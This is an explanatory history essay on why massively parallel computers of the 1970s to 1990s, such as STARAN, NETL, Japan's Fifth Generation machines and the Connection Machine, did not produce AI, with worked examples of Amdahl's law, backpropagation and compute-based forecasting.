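# Why earlier massively parallel machines failed to produce AI, and what that teaches forecasters

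## What the machines were, and what they were supposed to do

A massively parallel machine is a computer in which about a thousand or more processors work on the same problem at once. Between the 1970s and the early 1990s, companies and governments built parallel computers at or near this scale, and several of the builders expected them to lead to artificial intelligence (AI). These efforts included associative processors, which find data by comparing every stored item with a query at the same time; the Connection Machine, an American computer with up to 65,536 processors; and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build computers that reason using logic. None of them produced AI, although some were among the fastest computers of their day.

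Thinking Machines Corporation, which made the Connection Machine, is the clearest case. W. Daniel Hillis, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher there, wanted a parallel computer for developing AI software. In 1983 they started the company with Sheryl Handler, who ran it. Its brochure, reprinted in Taubes's *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (1995), promised "a truly intelligent machine" that would see, hear and speak. In June 1993 the company's CM-5 topped the first TOP500 list, a ranking of supercomputers by measured speed, and four more of its systems were in the top ten, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. In August 1994 Thinking Machines filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American firm reorganise under court protection, and laid off about a third of its 425 employees.

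### Serial and parallel computing

A conventional, or serial, computer has one processor that carries out instructions one after another, fetching data from a separate memory and writing the results back. Hillis (1985) argued in his doctoral thesis, *The Connection Machine*, that this arrangement wasted most of the hardware. In a large computer of the time, the processor took up two or three percent of the silicon and stayed busy, while the other 97 percent sat idle. Adding memory made matters worse, because every item still had to pass through the same narrow channel between memory and processor, called the "von Neumann bottleneck" after the mathematician John von Neumann.

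Parallel computers split work among many processors. Hillis gave the example of smoothing an image of a million points by replacing each point with the average of its four neighbours. If every point has its own small processor, each processor passes its value right, left, up and down, adding what it receives as it goes, so four million additions take as long as four. He also described finding the shortest path between two points in an irregular network of 10,000 points with about 100 links each. His direct translation of the method into Lisp, the main programming language of AI research, took about an hour on a serial VAX computer. With one processor per point, the same method takes about six steps. Hillis granted that a good programmer could speed up the serial version considerably, so this comparison overstates the gain.

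Designers of parallel machines had to decide how much independence to give each processor. In a SIMD machine (single instruction, multiple data), one controller broadcasts each instruction and all processors carry it out in step, each on its own data. In a MIMD machine (multiple instruction, multiple data), each processor runs its own program. SIMD saves hardware because thousands of processors share one control unit. It works very well when every item needs the same treatment, but badly when the treatment depends on the data. If half the processors need one branch of a program and half need the other, the controller must broadcast both branches in turn, leaving half the processors idle during each. The Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine* describes the CM-1, the first Connection Machine, as a SIMD computer whose 65,536 processors handled one bit at a time.

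The number of processors is a poor guide to speed. A Japanese computer with 140 powerful processors ranked first on the second TOP500 list, from November 1993, at 124 gigaflop/s (billions of arithmetic operations a second). The CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with 1,024 processors, reached 59.7 gigaflop/s (TOP500, 1993), a little under half of its theoretical peak of 131.

### Amdahl's law

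Extra processors can also speed up a given program only so much. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs went on managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. He thought careful design might halve that share, but that even then the data management alone would limit the speedup to five to seven times. His paper has no equations, and the formula named after him came later.

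To derive it, suppose a program takes one unit of time on one processor and that a share *s* of the work must run in sequence. The rest, 1 − *s*, splits evenly among *N* processors and takes (1 − *s*)/*N*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Suppose the sequential share of a job is *s* = 0.05 and the job runs on *N* = 65,536 processors, the size of a full CM-1. The parallel part shrinks from 0.95 of the original running time to about 0.0000145, so the whole job takes 0.0500145 of that time and the speed-up is about 20. With only 1,024 processors it is already 19.6, so 64 times as much hardware improves the speed-up by only about two percent. However many processors the designer adds, the speed-up never exceeds 1/*s*, which here is 20. To get even half of the ideal 65,536-fold gain, the programmer would have to keep the sequential share to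 about one part in 65,000.

This reasoning led many people to think massive parallelism was hopeless for most purposes. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, replied with measurements from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. Three physics programs there ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster than on one processor, although Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200 for their sequential shares of 0.4 to 0.8 percent. The results differ because Amdahl's formula fixes the size of the problem, whereas scientists with a bigger computer usually run a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, and wait about as long as before. The parallel part then grows with the machine, while the sequential part hardly grows. If *s′* is the sequential share of the time on the parallel machine, the scaled speed-up is *N* + (1 − *N*)*s′*, which is about 62,000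 for a 5 percent share and 65,536 processors.

Both formulas are correct, and each applies to some AI work. Amdahl's covers a program that answers one question from a fixed store of knowledge. Training a neural network is closer to Gustafson's case, because researchers with a faster computer tend to train a larger network on more examples.

### Symbolic AI and neural networks

Most AI researchers from the 1960s to the mid-1980s worked on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules and reasons by manipulating them. Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Enquiry* called the basis of this approach a physical symbol system, a set of physical patterns, or symbols, that can combine into larger expressions. These expressions were commonly stored in a semantic network, where each point stands for a concept and each link for a relation. A program that finds "my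 apple is an apple" and "apples are red" in the network can infer that my apple is red. Real knowledge needs hundreds of thousands of concepts, millions of links, and rules for exceptions and contradictions. Hillis wrote that a serial computer could take many hours to work out from such a network whether a dropped apple will fall, and he gave retrieving this kind of commonsense knowledge as one of the main reasons for designing the Connection Machine.

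A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, not explicit rules. The units are joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and turns the total into an output, often using a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience* (Hinton, 1992) describes a network that reads handwritten digits. It has 256 input units, one for each small patch of the image, nine "hidden" units in the middle and ten output units, one per digit, for a total of 2,394 weights. A program sets the weights by showing the network many labelled digits and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors.

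Backpropagation is the standard way to make the corrections. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made it widely known, though Hinton credits Paul Werbos with inventing it around 1974. Suppose an output unit gives 0.8 where the right answer is 1. The error measure changes with that output at a rate of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. Multiplying by the slope of the unit's curve, 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.16, gives −0.032. Multiplying that by the signal that came in along a connection, say 0.5, gives −0.016. The minus sign means that a slightly larger weight would reduce the error, so the program raises the weight a little. A hidden unit has no right answer of its own, so the program takes the figure equivalent to −0.032 for each output unit that the hidden unit feeds, multiplies it by the connecting weight and adds up the results. That sum takes the place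 of the −0.2. By repeating this one layer at a time, the program finds the correction for every weight in a single backward sweep.

Hinton warned in the same article that the method works best where training data are abundant. He also warned that learning time grows much faster than the network, because a bigger network needs more examples, more rounds of correction, and more arithmetic per example.

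### Counting computation, and forecasting with it

The usual unit for this arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying or adding two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is how many a machine does each second, and training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. For Hinton's digit reader, one multiplication and one addition per weight make about 4,800 FLOP to read a digit, and the backward sweep and the corrections bring a training example to very roughly 15,000. A million such examples would take 1.5 × 10^10 FLOP, which the CM-5 could do in a quarter of a second at its TOP500 speed. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. At the same speed, the CM-5 would have needed some 53,000 years. The unit suits some of the older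 machines badly. The CM-1, for example, had no facility for floating-point operations.

A compute-based forecast estimates how much training compute some level of AI requires, projects how fast the largest training runs will grow, and gives the date when they will reach that amount. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast, which based its estimates of the requirement partly on the size of the human brain and which Astral Codex Ten has since judged about twenty years too late. If the requirement is *R*, today's largest run is *C* and runs grow by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is log(*R*/*C*) / log(*g*). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, put the largest run it knew of at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for the model Grok 4, and its *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of leading language models at fivefold a year.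 With an illustrative requirement of 10^30 FLOP, the wait would be 4.7 years. A requirement ten times larger would add just 1.4 years. If training compute grew only as fast as chips improve per dollar, about 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold larger requirement would add almost six years. The method treats computing power as the main obstacle to advanced AI, which is close to what the builders of the parallel machines believed.

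### What "failed" means, and four explanations

People who say that these machines failed can mean that the company or programme ended. Thinking Machines failed in that sense, and in November 1995 it announced a plan to leave bankruptcy as a software business. But the bankruptcy is weak evidence about AI, because a firm can go under while its machines work as designed. Taubes blamed poor management and the choice of a market with few buyers, since hardly any AI laboratory could afford a $5 million computer.

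They can also mean that a machine did not do the AI tasks its builders had in mind. Hillis wanted a machine that could retrieve commonsense knowledge. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American military research agency that paid for much of the work, wanted weapons that could recognise targets and understand spoken orders. Evidence of this kind of failure has to come from what users did with the computers. Dave Waltz, who ran the company's AI group, told Taubes that many early customers did most of their computing on the floating-point processors of the CM-2, the next model, and ignored its 64,000 one-bit processors.

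The broadest meaning of "failed", and the one that matters most to a forecaster, is that the hope of machine intelligence went unmet. A machine could fail in this sense even if it did its AI tasks well, because those tasks might have little to do with intelligence. Hillis never promised that hardware would be enough. His thesis opens with "Someday, perhaps soon", and a few pages later he wrote that constructing an artificial intelligence was "not yet within our reach".

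People have offered four explanations for why these machines did not produce AI. The first is that they had far too little computing power, which fits Hillis's remark in Time's *Fast and Smart* that "you can't build artificial intelligence without faster supercomputers". The second is that their hardware and software did not suit neural networks, the method that later succeeded. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) explains the long delay in the acceptance of neural networks this way. The third is that they lacked data, because a network that learns from examples needs a great many. The fourth is that nobody yet knew what program to run. Hillis conceded that "we do not yet fully understand the algorithms of thinking".

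These explanations can all be true together. Hooker borrows from the opening of *Anna Karenina* the principle that success needs many things to go right, and that missing any one of them is enough to fail. A computer that is too slow looks much the same from outside as one with too little data, so the failure alone cannot show which shortage was decisive, or whether removing it would only have exposed the next.

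## Associative processors and Japan's Fifth Generation machines

Associative processors were the first of these machines. Their one special operation was searching a table by content, and they did it about as well as their designers claimed. They are useful evidence because if slow search had been holding AI back, machines that made search very fast should have moved it forward.

### Searching by content

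To find the record of a particular aircraft in an ordinary memory, a program must know the record's address or look through the records until it finds the right one. An associative memory finds records by their content. Minker (1971), in *An Overview of Associative or Content-Addressable Memory Systems*, lists the parts that make this possible. A comparand register holds the query, and a mask register selects which bits of the query to compare. A response store keeps one mark for each stored word, showing whether that word still matches, and a resolver locates the marked words at the end.

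Suppose a table holds five aircraft, each with its altitude band written as a three-bit number, and an air traffic controller wants every aircraft in band 101. All five words start with a mark. The machine broadcasts the first bit of the query, a 1, and every word compares it with its own first bit at the same time. Aircraft C has a 0 there and loses its mark. The second bit of the query, a 0, clears B's mark, and the third, a 1, clears E's.

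| Aircraft | Altitude band | Marked after bit 1 | Marked after bit 2 | Marked after bit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 110 | yes | no | no |
| C | 011 | no | no | no |
| D | 101 | yes | yes | yes |
| E | 100 | yes | yes | no |

The machine can now broadcast an instruction, such as "set the warning flag", that only A and D carry out. If a program needs to read the matches, the resolver gives the position of the first marked word. The machine reads that word and clears its mark, and the resolver then gives the position of the next one.

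The search took three comparisons because the altitude band has three bits. Searching five thousand aircraft would also take three if every word had its own comparison circuit, and searching a 32-bit field would take 32 regardless of the table's length. The time to read out the matches depends on how many there are, not on the size of the table.

Programmers of ordinary computers had a cheap substitute for part of this. Minker describes software that used hash coding, which calculates where to store a record from the record's own content, such as the letters of a name, and later repeats the calculation to go almost straight to it. Hash coding finds only exact matches on a key chosen in advance, while an associative memory can search on any combination of bits.

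According to *The comparative cost of associative memory*, chips with comparison circuits built into the memory cost about five to nine times as much per bit as ordinary memory chips in standard packaging. Minker repeated an earlier survey's conclusion that, outside a few applications, the superiority of associative machines "is only implied, not proved". Small associative memories had shown no particular advantage in looking up dictionary entries for machine translation, and a study of their use in compilers found that loading the memory took too long.

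### STARAN

Goodyear Aerospace, a subsidiary of the American tyre company, tried to supply the missing proof. It had built an experimental associative processor for the US Air Force by 1969, and in May 1972 it introduced a commercial one, STARAN, at a transport exhibition in Washington. Rudolph and Batcher's *A Productive Implementation of an Associative Array Processor* describes a machine built from modules, each with 256 words of 256 bits and a one-bit processor for every word. A system could have up to 32 modules, or 8,192 processors, but the systems that Goodyear and its customers timed had at most four modules.

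STARAN also did arithmetic one bit at a time. To add two numbers stored in the same word, that word's processor added the lowest bits, kept the carry and moved up to the next pair of bits. Each step took less than 700 billionths of a second, so a 32-bit addition took about 22 microseconds. A machine with four modules had 1,024 processors adding at once and did about 40 million additions a second. Adding a single pair took just as long, so a program that could add only one pair at a time did about 45,000 additions a second.

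Air traffic control suited STARAN well because it applies the same test to many similar records. In the 1972 demonstrations, STARAN took live radar data, matched each new radar report against every existing track, and predicted collisions by comparing the future positions of up to 100 chosen aircraft with those of all the others. With 400 aircraft, all the programs together took under 200 milliseconds for each two-second radar sector, less than a tenth of the time available. The programs took about three person-years to write. *RADCAP* (1974) describes the STARAN that the Air Force put at its Rome Air Development Center in New York State, where it worked alongside a conventional Honeywell computer.

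Goodyear Aerospace's *Study of Associative Processing for Intelligence Applications* (1975) is about the work of an intelligence agency, not AI. An unnamed US government customer wanted to know whether STARAN would speed up its computing, which included cleaning up photographs, searching documents and correcting errors in intercepted signals. The study's summary estimates speed-ups of 2 to 4,000 times over an IBM 360/195, one of the most powerful computers of the day. The lowest estimate is for image statistics, where the program must count pixels one by one. The highest is for a method of finding edges that subtracts each pixel from its neighbours, which STARAN could do for a whole column at a time.

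Goodyear checked one of these estimates by writing and running the program, which smoothed an image of 512 by 512 pixels by averaging each pixel with its neighbours. STARAN took 0.17 seconds. The agency's own program, written to run as fast as possible on the IBM, took 8.04 seconds. STARAN was therefore more than 40 times faster, but on the part of the job that suited it best. Neither time includes moving the image between disc and processor, which Goodyear put at about 3 seconds for a STARAN with ordinary discs. If the IBM needed the same 3 seconds, the whole job would run only about three and a half times faster on STARAN, because the disc transfer limits the speedup just as sequential work does in Amdahl's argument.

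The document search shows that STARAN's search time was independent of table size only while the table fit in its memory. The agency's 105,000 documents came to 200 million characters, far more than STARAN could hold, so it would have had to search them in batches. Goodyear estimated that the searching would take 3.94 seconds with 8 modules, 1.97 with 16 and 0.98 with 32. A STARAN large enough to hold everything would have needed one search of 600 microseconds. With ordinary discs the search time hardly mattered, because reading the documents from disc took 128 seconds.

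Goodyear was selling the machine, so a test by another company is better evidence. Boeing's computing subsidiary programmed STARAN for the Air Force to track aircraft from the bearings of their radar-jamming signals. *Associative Processor Application Study* (Lee, Katz and colleagues, 1976) compared it with an IBM 360/65, a slower machine than the 360/195. The two took the same time at about 20 tracks, and at 64 tracks STARAN was up to about three times faster. Floating-point arithmetic, which this STARAN did in software, took as much as 95 percent of the processing time. STARAN's advantage over a conventional computer therefore depended heavily on the kind of arithmetic, and fell from dozens of times on small whole numbers to about three times on the calculations needed for radar tracking.

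### Semantic networks in hardware

Scott Fahlman, then a doctoral student at MIT, wanted parallel search for AI itself. His *A System for Representing and Using Real-World Knowledge* (1977) treated finding stored facts as a solved problem, since hash tables already did it. The hard part was inferring facts that nobody had stored. A person who learns that Clyde is an elephant knows at once how many legs Clyde has and that he would make a bad pet in a small flat. A program has to infer this by following links, as with the red apple. Fahlman thought that people know millions of concepts as rich as "elephant".

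His answer was NETL, a design for a semantic network with a tiny processor for every concept and every link. A concept could hold about a dozen one-bit markers, and a link could pass a marker from one concept to the next. An external serial computer controlled the network. To find everything both grey and large, it would put one marker on everything grey and another on everything large, then identify the concepts with both. Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski (1983), in *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI*, point out that a serial machine needs time proportional to the size of the smallest set it is intersecting, whereas NETL can intersect sets in a single operation once their members are marked.

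NETL's speedup on inheritance depends on the shape of the network. To mark every kind of animal, a serial program visits each one, whereas NETL passes markers down the "is a" links in parallel and finishes when they reach the end of the longest chain. If every kind has ten sub-kinds, six levels hold more than a million entries, and NETL needs about six steps, but if the entries form a single chain, it needs as many steps as a serial machine. NETL could also let Clyde inherit the description of an elephant without copying it, and cancel any detail that did not fit him.

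Fahlman ran NETL only in simulation, on a conventional computer, but two other gaps mattered more. First, the system had no working way to learn, so people had to enter its knowledge. Fahlman sketched how it might form new categories by noticing features that examples shared, but wrote that none of this was running yet. Second, NETL could find an animal with exactly the listed features, but real recognition has to cope with features that are faint, missing or wrong. Fahlman and colleagues judged machines of this type "very poor" at such inexact matching, and thought them unsuitable for recognising objects that had been turned or resized.

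The 1983 paper proposed two alternatives. Thistle would pass numbers along weighted links and add them up, which suits imperfect evidence, but there was "no known learning procedure" for the weights, so programmers would have had to set them by hand. The Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off partly at random, could learn but still needed large-scale tests. Three years later Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams publicised backpropagation, which can learn such weights. By then Hillis had taken NETL as a starting point for the Connection Machine, and other groups were turning the marker-passing design into hardware.

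One of these was IXM2, from a Japanese team. According to *The IXM2 Parallel Associative Processor for AI* (1994), it began as a faithful implementation of NETL and became a general SIMD machine used mainly for translating speech. *IXM2* (Higuchi, Furuya and Handa, 1991) describes 64 associative processors sharing 256K words of associative memory, enough to process 65,536 concepts at once. Combining sets and passing markers took roughly constant time, however many of those concepts were involved. As with STARAN, this holds only while the network fits in the memory, and 65,536 concepts is well short of the millions Fahlman had in mind.

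The Semantic Network Array Processor (SNAP), an American machine, passed markers that could carry numbers as well as single bits, so a program could score competing interpretations of a sentence. Kitano (1991), in *High Performance Natural Language Processing on Semantic Network Array Processor*, used it for the central part of an experimental speech translation system, which worked out the structure of a sentence in milliseconds. A speaker takes seconds to finish a sentence, so speed was no longer the problem for sentences the system covered. Covering more of the language meant adding more examples and links between concepts.

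SPACE (Symbolic Processing in Associative Computing Elements), designed in the early 1990s by Denis Howe and Krste Asanović, put a comparison circuit beside every word of memory to speed up symbol matching. Like the other machines, it sped up this kind of operation but left people to write the knowledge. Researchers were still starting new associative machines in 1993. *Associative Processing* (Roberts, 1993) describes one under development that was meant to run neural networks as well as semantic networks.

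### The Fifth Generation project

These projects were small. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) shared their faith in symbolic AI and backed it on a far larger scale, announcing its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The machines were called "fifth generation" because they were meant to follow four generations of computers built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very large-scale chips. In 1982 MITI set up a research institute, ICOT, under Kazuhiro Fuchi, and staffed it largely with engineers lent by Japanese computer companies.

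ICOT chose logic programming as the base for everything else. A logic program consists of facts and rules, and running it means proving something from them. For example, a rule might state that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find Ann's grandchildren, the machine matches the query to this rule, finds Ann's children, and then looks for the children of each. If Ann has three children, three processors can each search for the children of one. Prolog, the best-known logic language, leaves this search to the computer, so ICOT hoped that programmers could get parallel speed without planning it themselves.

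Each match between a question and a rule counts as one logical inference. Serial computers of the early 1980s performed roughly 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second, and the plan was to reach 100 million to 1 billion with a machine of about a thousand processors. One inference takes 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, so even the lower target required at least 10 billion instructions a second. The early plans also included ambitious applications, such as machine translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy.

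ICOT began with a single-processor workstation, the Personal Sequential Inference machine, which ran at about 30,000 inferences a second in the mid-1980s. By 1988 it had linked 64 processors of a later version into the Multi-PSI. Its partner companies then built five models of the Parallel Inference Machine, with between 16 and 512 processors. By 1992 the largest had peak speeds on the order of 100 million inferences a second, at the bottom of the target range. Peak speeds like these come from very short programs, such as joining two lists, that keep every processor busy. The speed on a real task depends on how evenly the work divides among the processors.

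To run logic programs on many processors, ICOT had to give up Prolog's automatic search through alternative rules, which was part of what had made logic programming attractive. Its parallel language, KL1, lets a processor commit to one rule as soon as that rule's opening conditions hold, and discard the other rules that might have applied. No processor ever has to undo its work, which makes hundreds of them much easier to coordinate, but the programmer has to write any search through the alternatives.

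Some programs used the machines very well. MGTP, a theorem prover written at ICOT, used up to 256 processors to settle several open questions about quasigroups (tables in which each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column). The work suited parallel machines because it splits into many independent cases, which was far less true of other rule-based programs of the period. ICOT also wrote programs for legal reasoning, comparing proteins and laying out chips, and an operating system for the parallel machines.

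The project cost over 50 billion yen, about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates. At its closing conference that year, ICOT said it had established the technology of parallel inference, which was true, and MITI offered the software free. Outsiders compared the result with what they had heard in 1983, when Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's book *The Fifth Generation* presented the project as a Japanese bid to lead the world in computing. Britain and the United States had started large programmes partly in reply. The press had spread the idea of computers that would converse, translate and reason like experts, and by that standard the project failed. The original plans did include translation, but ICOT had narrowed its work to inference machines and their software in the early years. A panel of American researchers led by Feigenbaum reported in 1993 that ICOT had done well in parallel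 computing for symbolic programs but had added little to AI itself.

The machines came close to the planned inference speed, which was at least a thousand times what was available at the start, but the planned applications did not follow. Drawing conclusions from written rules faster was therefore not enough for translation or conversation, at least with the rules that people had managed to write. The result is much weaker evidence about whether more computing power would have helped neural networks, because ICOT was not trying to build them.

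ICOT's special hardware also became outdated quickly, because commodity processors improved so much while ICOT was designing its own. By the early 1990s, Prolog programs compiled with a good compiler ran on an ordinary workstation at roughly the speed of one processor in a Parallel Inference Machine. MITI paid for two more years of work after 1992. The main product was KLIC, a compiler that translated KL1 programs into C so that they could run on standard computers.

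## The Connection Machine, 1981 to 1994

In September 1981, a month before Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, Hillis wrote a memo at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory about programs becoming slower as they became smarter, which he saw as a paradox. AI programs then used a few hundred facts and took minutes to make decisions that were needed in seconds. With a few million facts, he wrote, they would take years. He did not expect faster components to solve the problem. Even in a supercomputer packed into a six-inch cube, a signal would need about a nanosecond to cross from corner to corner, and a machine with that cycle time would be less than a hundred times faster than those already available.

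Hillis's proposal took up the idea behind Fahlman's NETL, which was to give every concept and every link in a semantic network its own small processor. Because NETL passed one-bit markers, it could mark all the men in a family tree, or all the fathers, but it would have needed a separate marker for each person to find a man listed by mistake as his own father. Hillis's cells could also store and send addresses, so every man's cell could simultaneously compare its own address with his father's. Hillis planned a prototype of about a hundred thousand cells and said the design was "not meant to be a general-purpose parallel computer".

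### The promise and the money

Hillis's 1985 thesis gives the example of a Picasso picture that anyone can describe at a glance as a group of people and horses. To do the same, a computer would have to find the lines and regions, build a three-dimensional model, match the shapes against a library of known forms, and use common sense, such as the expectation that a horse has a tail. Hillis thought people knew just enough about each step to attempt such a program for simple pictures, but that the fastest existing computers would take many days to run it. The Connection Machine was meant to solve the speed problem.

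The Connection Machine was too expensive for a university laboratory to build. According to Taubes, CBS founder William Paley and other investors put $16 million into Thinking Machines, although the company had no business plan. *'Electronic Brain' Worthy of Name* (Garfinkel, 1990) gave the total raised as $65 million, from investors who could wait for a return.

Military money came from DARPA, which had launched its Strategic Computing programme partly out of fear that Japan would take the lead. DARPA planned to spend $600 million on it in the first five years, with a strong emphasis on symbolic processing. *Thinking Machines Corporation*, a history that MIT students wrote from interviews with former staff, also mentions Fortune magazine's forecast that the market for intelligent computers would be worth $500 billion by 1993.

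DARPA had already paid for one famous parallel computer, the 64-processor ILLIAC IV. Eric Gilliam, who writes histories of DARPA projects, says it cost $31 million instead of the expected $8 million, reached a twentieth of its intended speed and was very hard to program. He thinks these troubles strongly influenced how DARPA managed its later investment in Thinking Machines. The company received a $4.5 million contract from DARPA in 1984 and had about two years to build one of the world's fastest computers.

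### How the CM-1 suited symbolic AI

The full CM-1 had 65,536 processors, each with 4,096 bits of memory, packed sixteen to a chip. A conventional computer, called the host or front end, ran the main program and sent instructions to the processors. Hillis and his colleagues made each main design choice with symbolic programs in mind.

Each processor worked on one bit at a time. *Architecture and Applications of the Connection Machine*, a 1988 paper by Tucker and Robertson of the company's staff, gives 0.75 microseconds per bit, so a 32-bit addition took about 24 microseconds. One processor was no faster than a STARAN processor from 1972. The CM-1 had 64 times as many processors as the largest STARAN Goodyear timed, and the CM-1's processors together did about two billion additions a second.

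One-bit processors suit symbolic programs because much of the data is very small. A marker on a concept is one bit, and a character or a code for an object's type needs only a few. The CM-1 could set a marker in one step, while a conventional 32-bit processor would waste most of its width on the same job. One-bit processors are slow at multiplication, however. The simplest method adds a shifted copy of one number for each bit of the other, so multiplying two 24-bit numbers takes about 576 steps, or more than 400 microseconds.

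Hillis also defended the small memory. Lisp builds lists and trees out of small cells that point to one another, and he wanted the Connection Machine to do the same, with one processor for each cell. He estimated that a cell needed 288 bits: 128 for three addresses and a type code, 128 for intermediate results, and 32 for flags. The CM-1 had fourteen times that much per processor. He acknowledged that computer architects had almost always provided too little memory, but suggested that the total across the machine might matter more than the amount per processor.

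Semantic networks have no regular shape, so any processor had to be able to send a message to any other. The company wired the 4,096 chips as a twelve-dimensional hypercube. Thiel's *The Connection Machines CM-1 and CM-2* credits this layout to the physicist Richard Feynman, who spent his summers working at the company. Each chip had a twelve-bit number and a wire to each of the twelve chips whose numbers differed from its own in one bit. For example, a message from a chip whose number ended in 101 to one ending in 110, with all the other bits the same, could go first to the chip ending in 100, which changes the last bit, and then to its destination, which changes the middle one. No message needed more than twelve such hops, whereas a message between opposite corners of a 64-by-64 square grid would have needed 126. The wiring was fixed, but a link between two concepts was only an address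 in a processor's memory, so a program could change the links at any time.

Messages were still slow compared with arithmetic. On the CM-2, the next model, sending a 32-bit number between arbitrary processors typically took about 600 microseconds, more than twenty times as long as adding two such numbers. Sending it to a neighbouring processor on a grid took 96 microseconds. Image processing fits a grid, but semantic networks, the application that had inspired the machine, need arbitrary connections, so they mostly had to use the slower form of communication.

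Hillis first imagined a MIMD machine, but he changed his mind because a separate program for every processor would take too much memory or network traffic. The CM-1's instructions were 96 bits wide, and storing 42 of them would have left almost no room for data in a processor's memory. If a million processors fetched their instructions through the network instead, it would have to carry about 100 million bits for every step. Under SIMD control, one copy of the program served all the processors. Hillis thought SIMD was also faster for problems with a regular pattern of control, which he believed included many AI problems.

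The language was a parallel version of Lisp called \*Lisp ("star Lisp"). Hillis chose Lisp because it handled symbols well and most AI researchers already knew it. Scientists and engineers used Fortran, which the CM-1 could not run.

### When the CM-1 appeared

Sources date the CM-1 differently because Thinking Machines first demonstrated it in 1985 and launched it commercially in 1986. The Computer History Museum's *CM-1* gives 1985, while the MIT history gives May 1985 in one place and April 1986 in another. According to Tucker and Robertson's chronology, Thinking Machines had built a prototype with 16,384 processors by the end of 1984, demonstrated what the machine could do in May 1985, and had a full machine with 65,536 processors working by November. The commercial launch came in April 1986, and the first machines went to MIT and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer that summer. Taubes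 dates the CM-2 to April 1986, but that was the CM-1's launch, and the CM-2 followed in April 1987.

### The CM-1 in use

The company's own demonstrations included document search. Gerard Salton, a professor at Cornell University who tried text retrieval on the CM-1, reported "horrible" results. The machine could search only documents already loaded into its processors' memories. Each memory held 512 characters, roughly 85 words, and the whole machine held 32 megabytes.

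Loading more text was slow because, according to Waltz, files could only enter through the front-end computer. Hillis's thesis had specified an input channel of 500 million bits a second, which could have filled the memory in about half a second. But Tucker and Robertson write that the company did not build the input and output system until the CM-2. As with STARAN, a fast search helped users little when the data arrived slowly.

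The small memories also hurt semantic networks. A concept that needed more than 4,096 bits had to be spread over several processors, which then had to exchange messages to use it, and sending messages was the slow part of the machine's operation.

The CM-1's lack of floating-point arithmetic mattered to AI as well as to physics. Craig Stanfill, who worked in Waltz's AI group, was developing memory-based reasoning, which handles a new case by comparing it with every stored case and copying the closest matches. He found that floating-point processors helped calculate which cases were closest. His finding undercut one of the assumptions behind the CM-1, that AI programs would have little use for heavy arithmetic.

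Stanfill later called the CM-1 "a toy" for many of its intended uses, and Waltz called its design "half-baked". Both were speaking in 1997, after the company had failed, which may have made their judgments harsher. But the company's actions at the time support their criticism. Its next model had more memory, a fast disc system and floating-point chips, the three things these users had lacked.

A better machine would still have had few buyers. Much AI research was done in universities, and Thinking Machines sold CM-1s to MIT's AI laboratory and other university laboratories at large discounts. Taubes counts seven sales, most subsidised by DARPA. Garfinkel writes that a dozen CM-1s had been upgraded by the end of 1988, though that figure may include machines the company had not sold. On either count, the AI market Fortune had forecast had not appeared. Hillis decided that the company would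 have to create that market itself and earn its money from some other business in the meantime.

### From AI to scientific computing

The staff disagreed about what that business should be. Howard Resnikoff, the research director, wanted to keep working on AI but with a different machine, whose processors would be connected as a tree. Brewster Kahle, one of the CM-1's chief architects, wanted to move towards AI software. Waltz and Stanfill favoured searching business databases. Jim Bailey, the marketing director, argued that only scientific computing could keep the company growing as fast as it wanted, and the managers tended to agree with him. In spring 1986 a company workshop on scientific computing concluded that the next machine needed standard floating-point hardware.

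The CM-2 kept the one-bit processors and SIMD control, and changed much of what surrounded them.

| | CM-1 | CM-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial launch | April 1986 | April 1987 |
| Memory per processor | 4,096 bits | 65,536 bits |
| Memory of a full machine | 32 megabytes | 512 megabytes |
| Floating-point chips | none | up to 2,048 |
| Fast disc system | none | up to 320 megabytes a second |
| Main languages | parallel Lisp | parallel Lisp, C and Fortran |

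The floating-point chips needed data in a different layout from the one the processors used. Each chip served 32 one-bit processors, and each processor stored a number one bit after another down the length of its own memory. Reading a row of memory across the 32 processors therefore gave one bit from each of 32 different numbers, but a floating-point chip needed all 32 bits of the same number. The engineers added a chip that collected 32 rows and transposed them, so that each number's bits were together, before passing them on. Tucker and Robertson report that the floating-point hardware made floating-point calculations more than twenty times faster. Multiplying two large matrices typically ran at over 5 gigaflop/s, and evaluating polynomials, which needs no messages between processors, at over 20.

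Fortran was a harder change for a company full of Lisp programmers. CM Fortran let a scientist write a single statement that applied to a whole array, and the compiler spread the work over the processors. The company also worked with the committee drafting the next Fortran standard, so that its parallel programs would use standard features. Existing Fortran programs could run, but users usually had to rewrite them in terms of whole arrays to make them fast.

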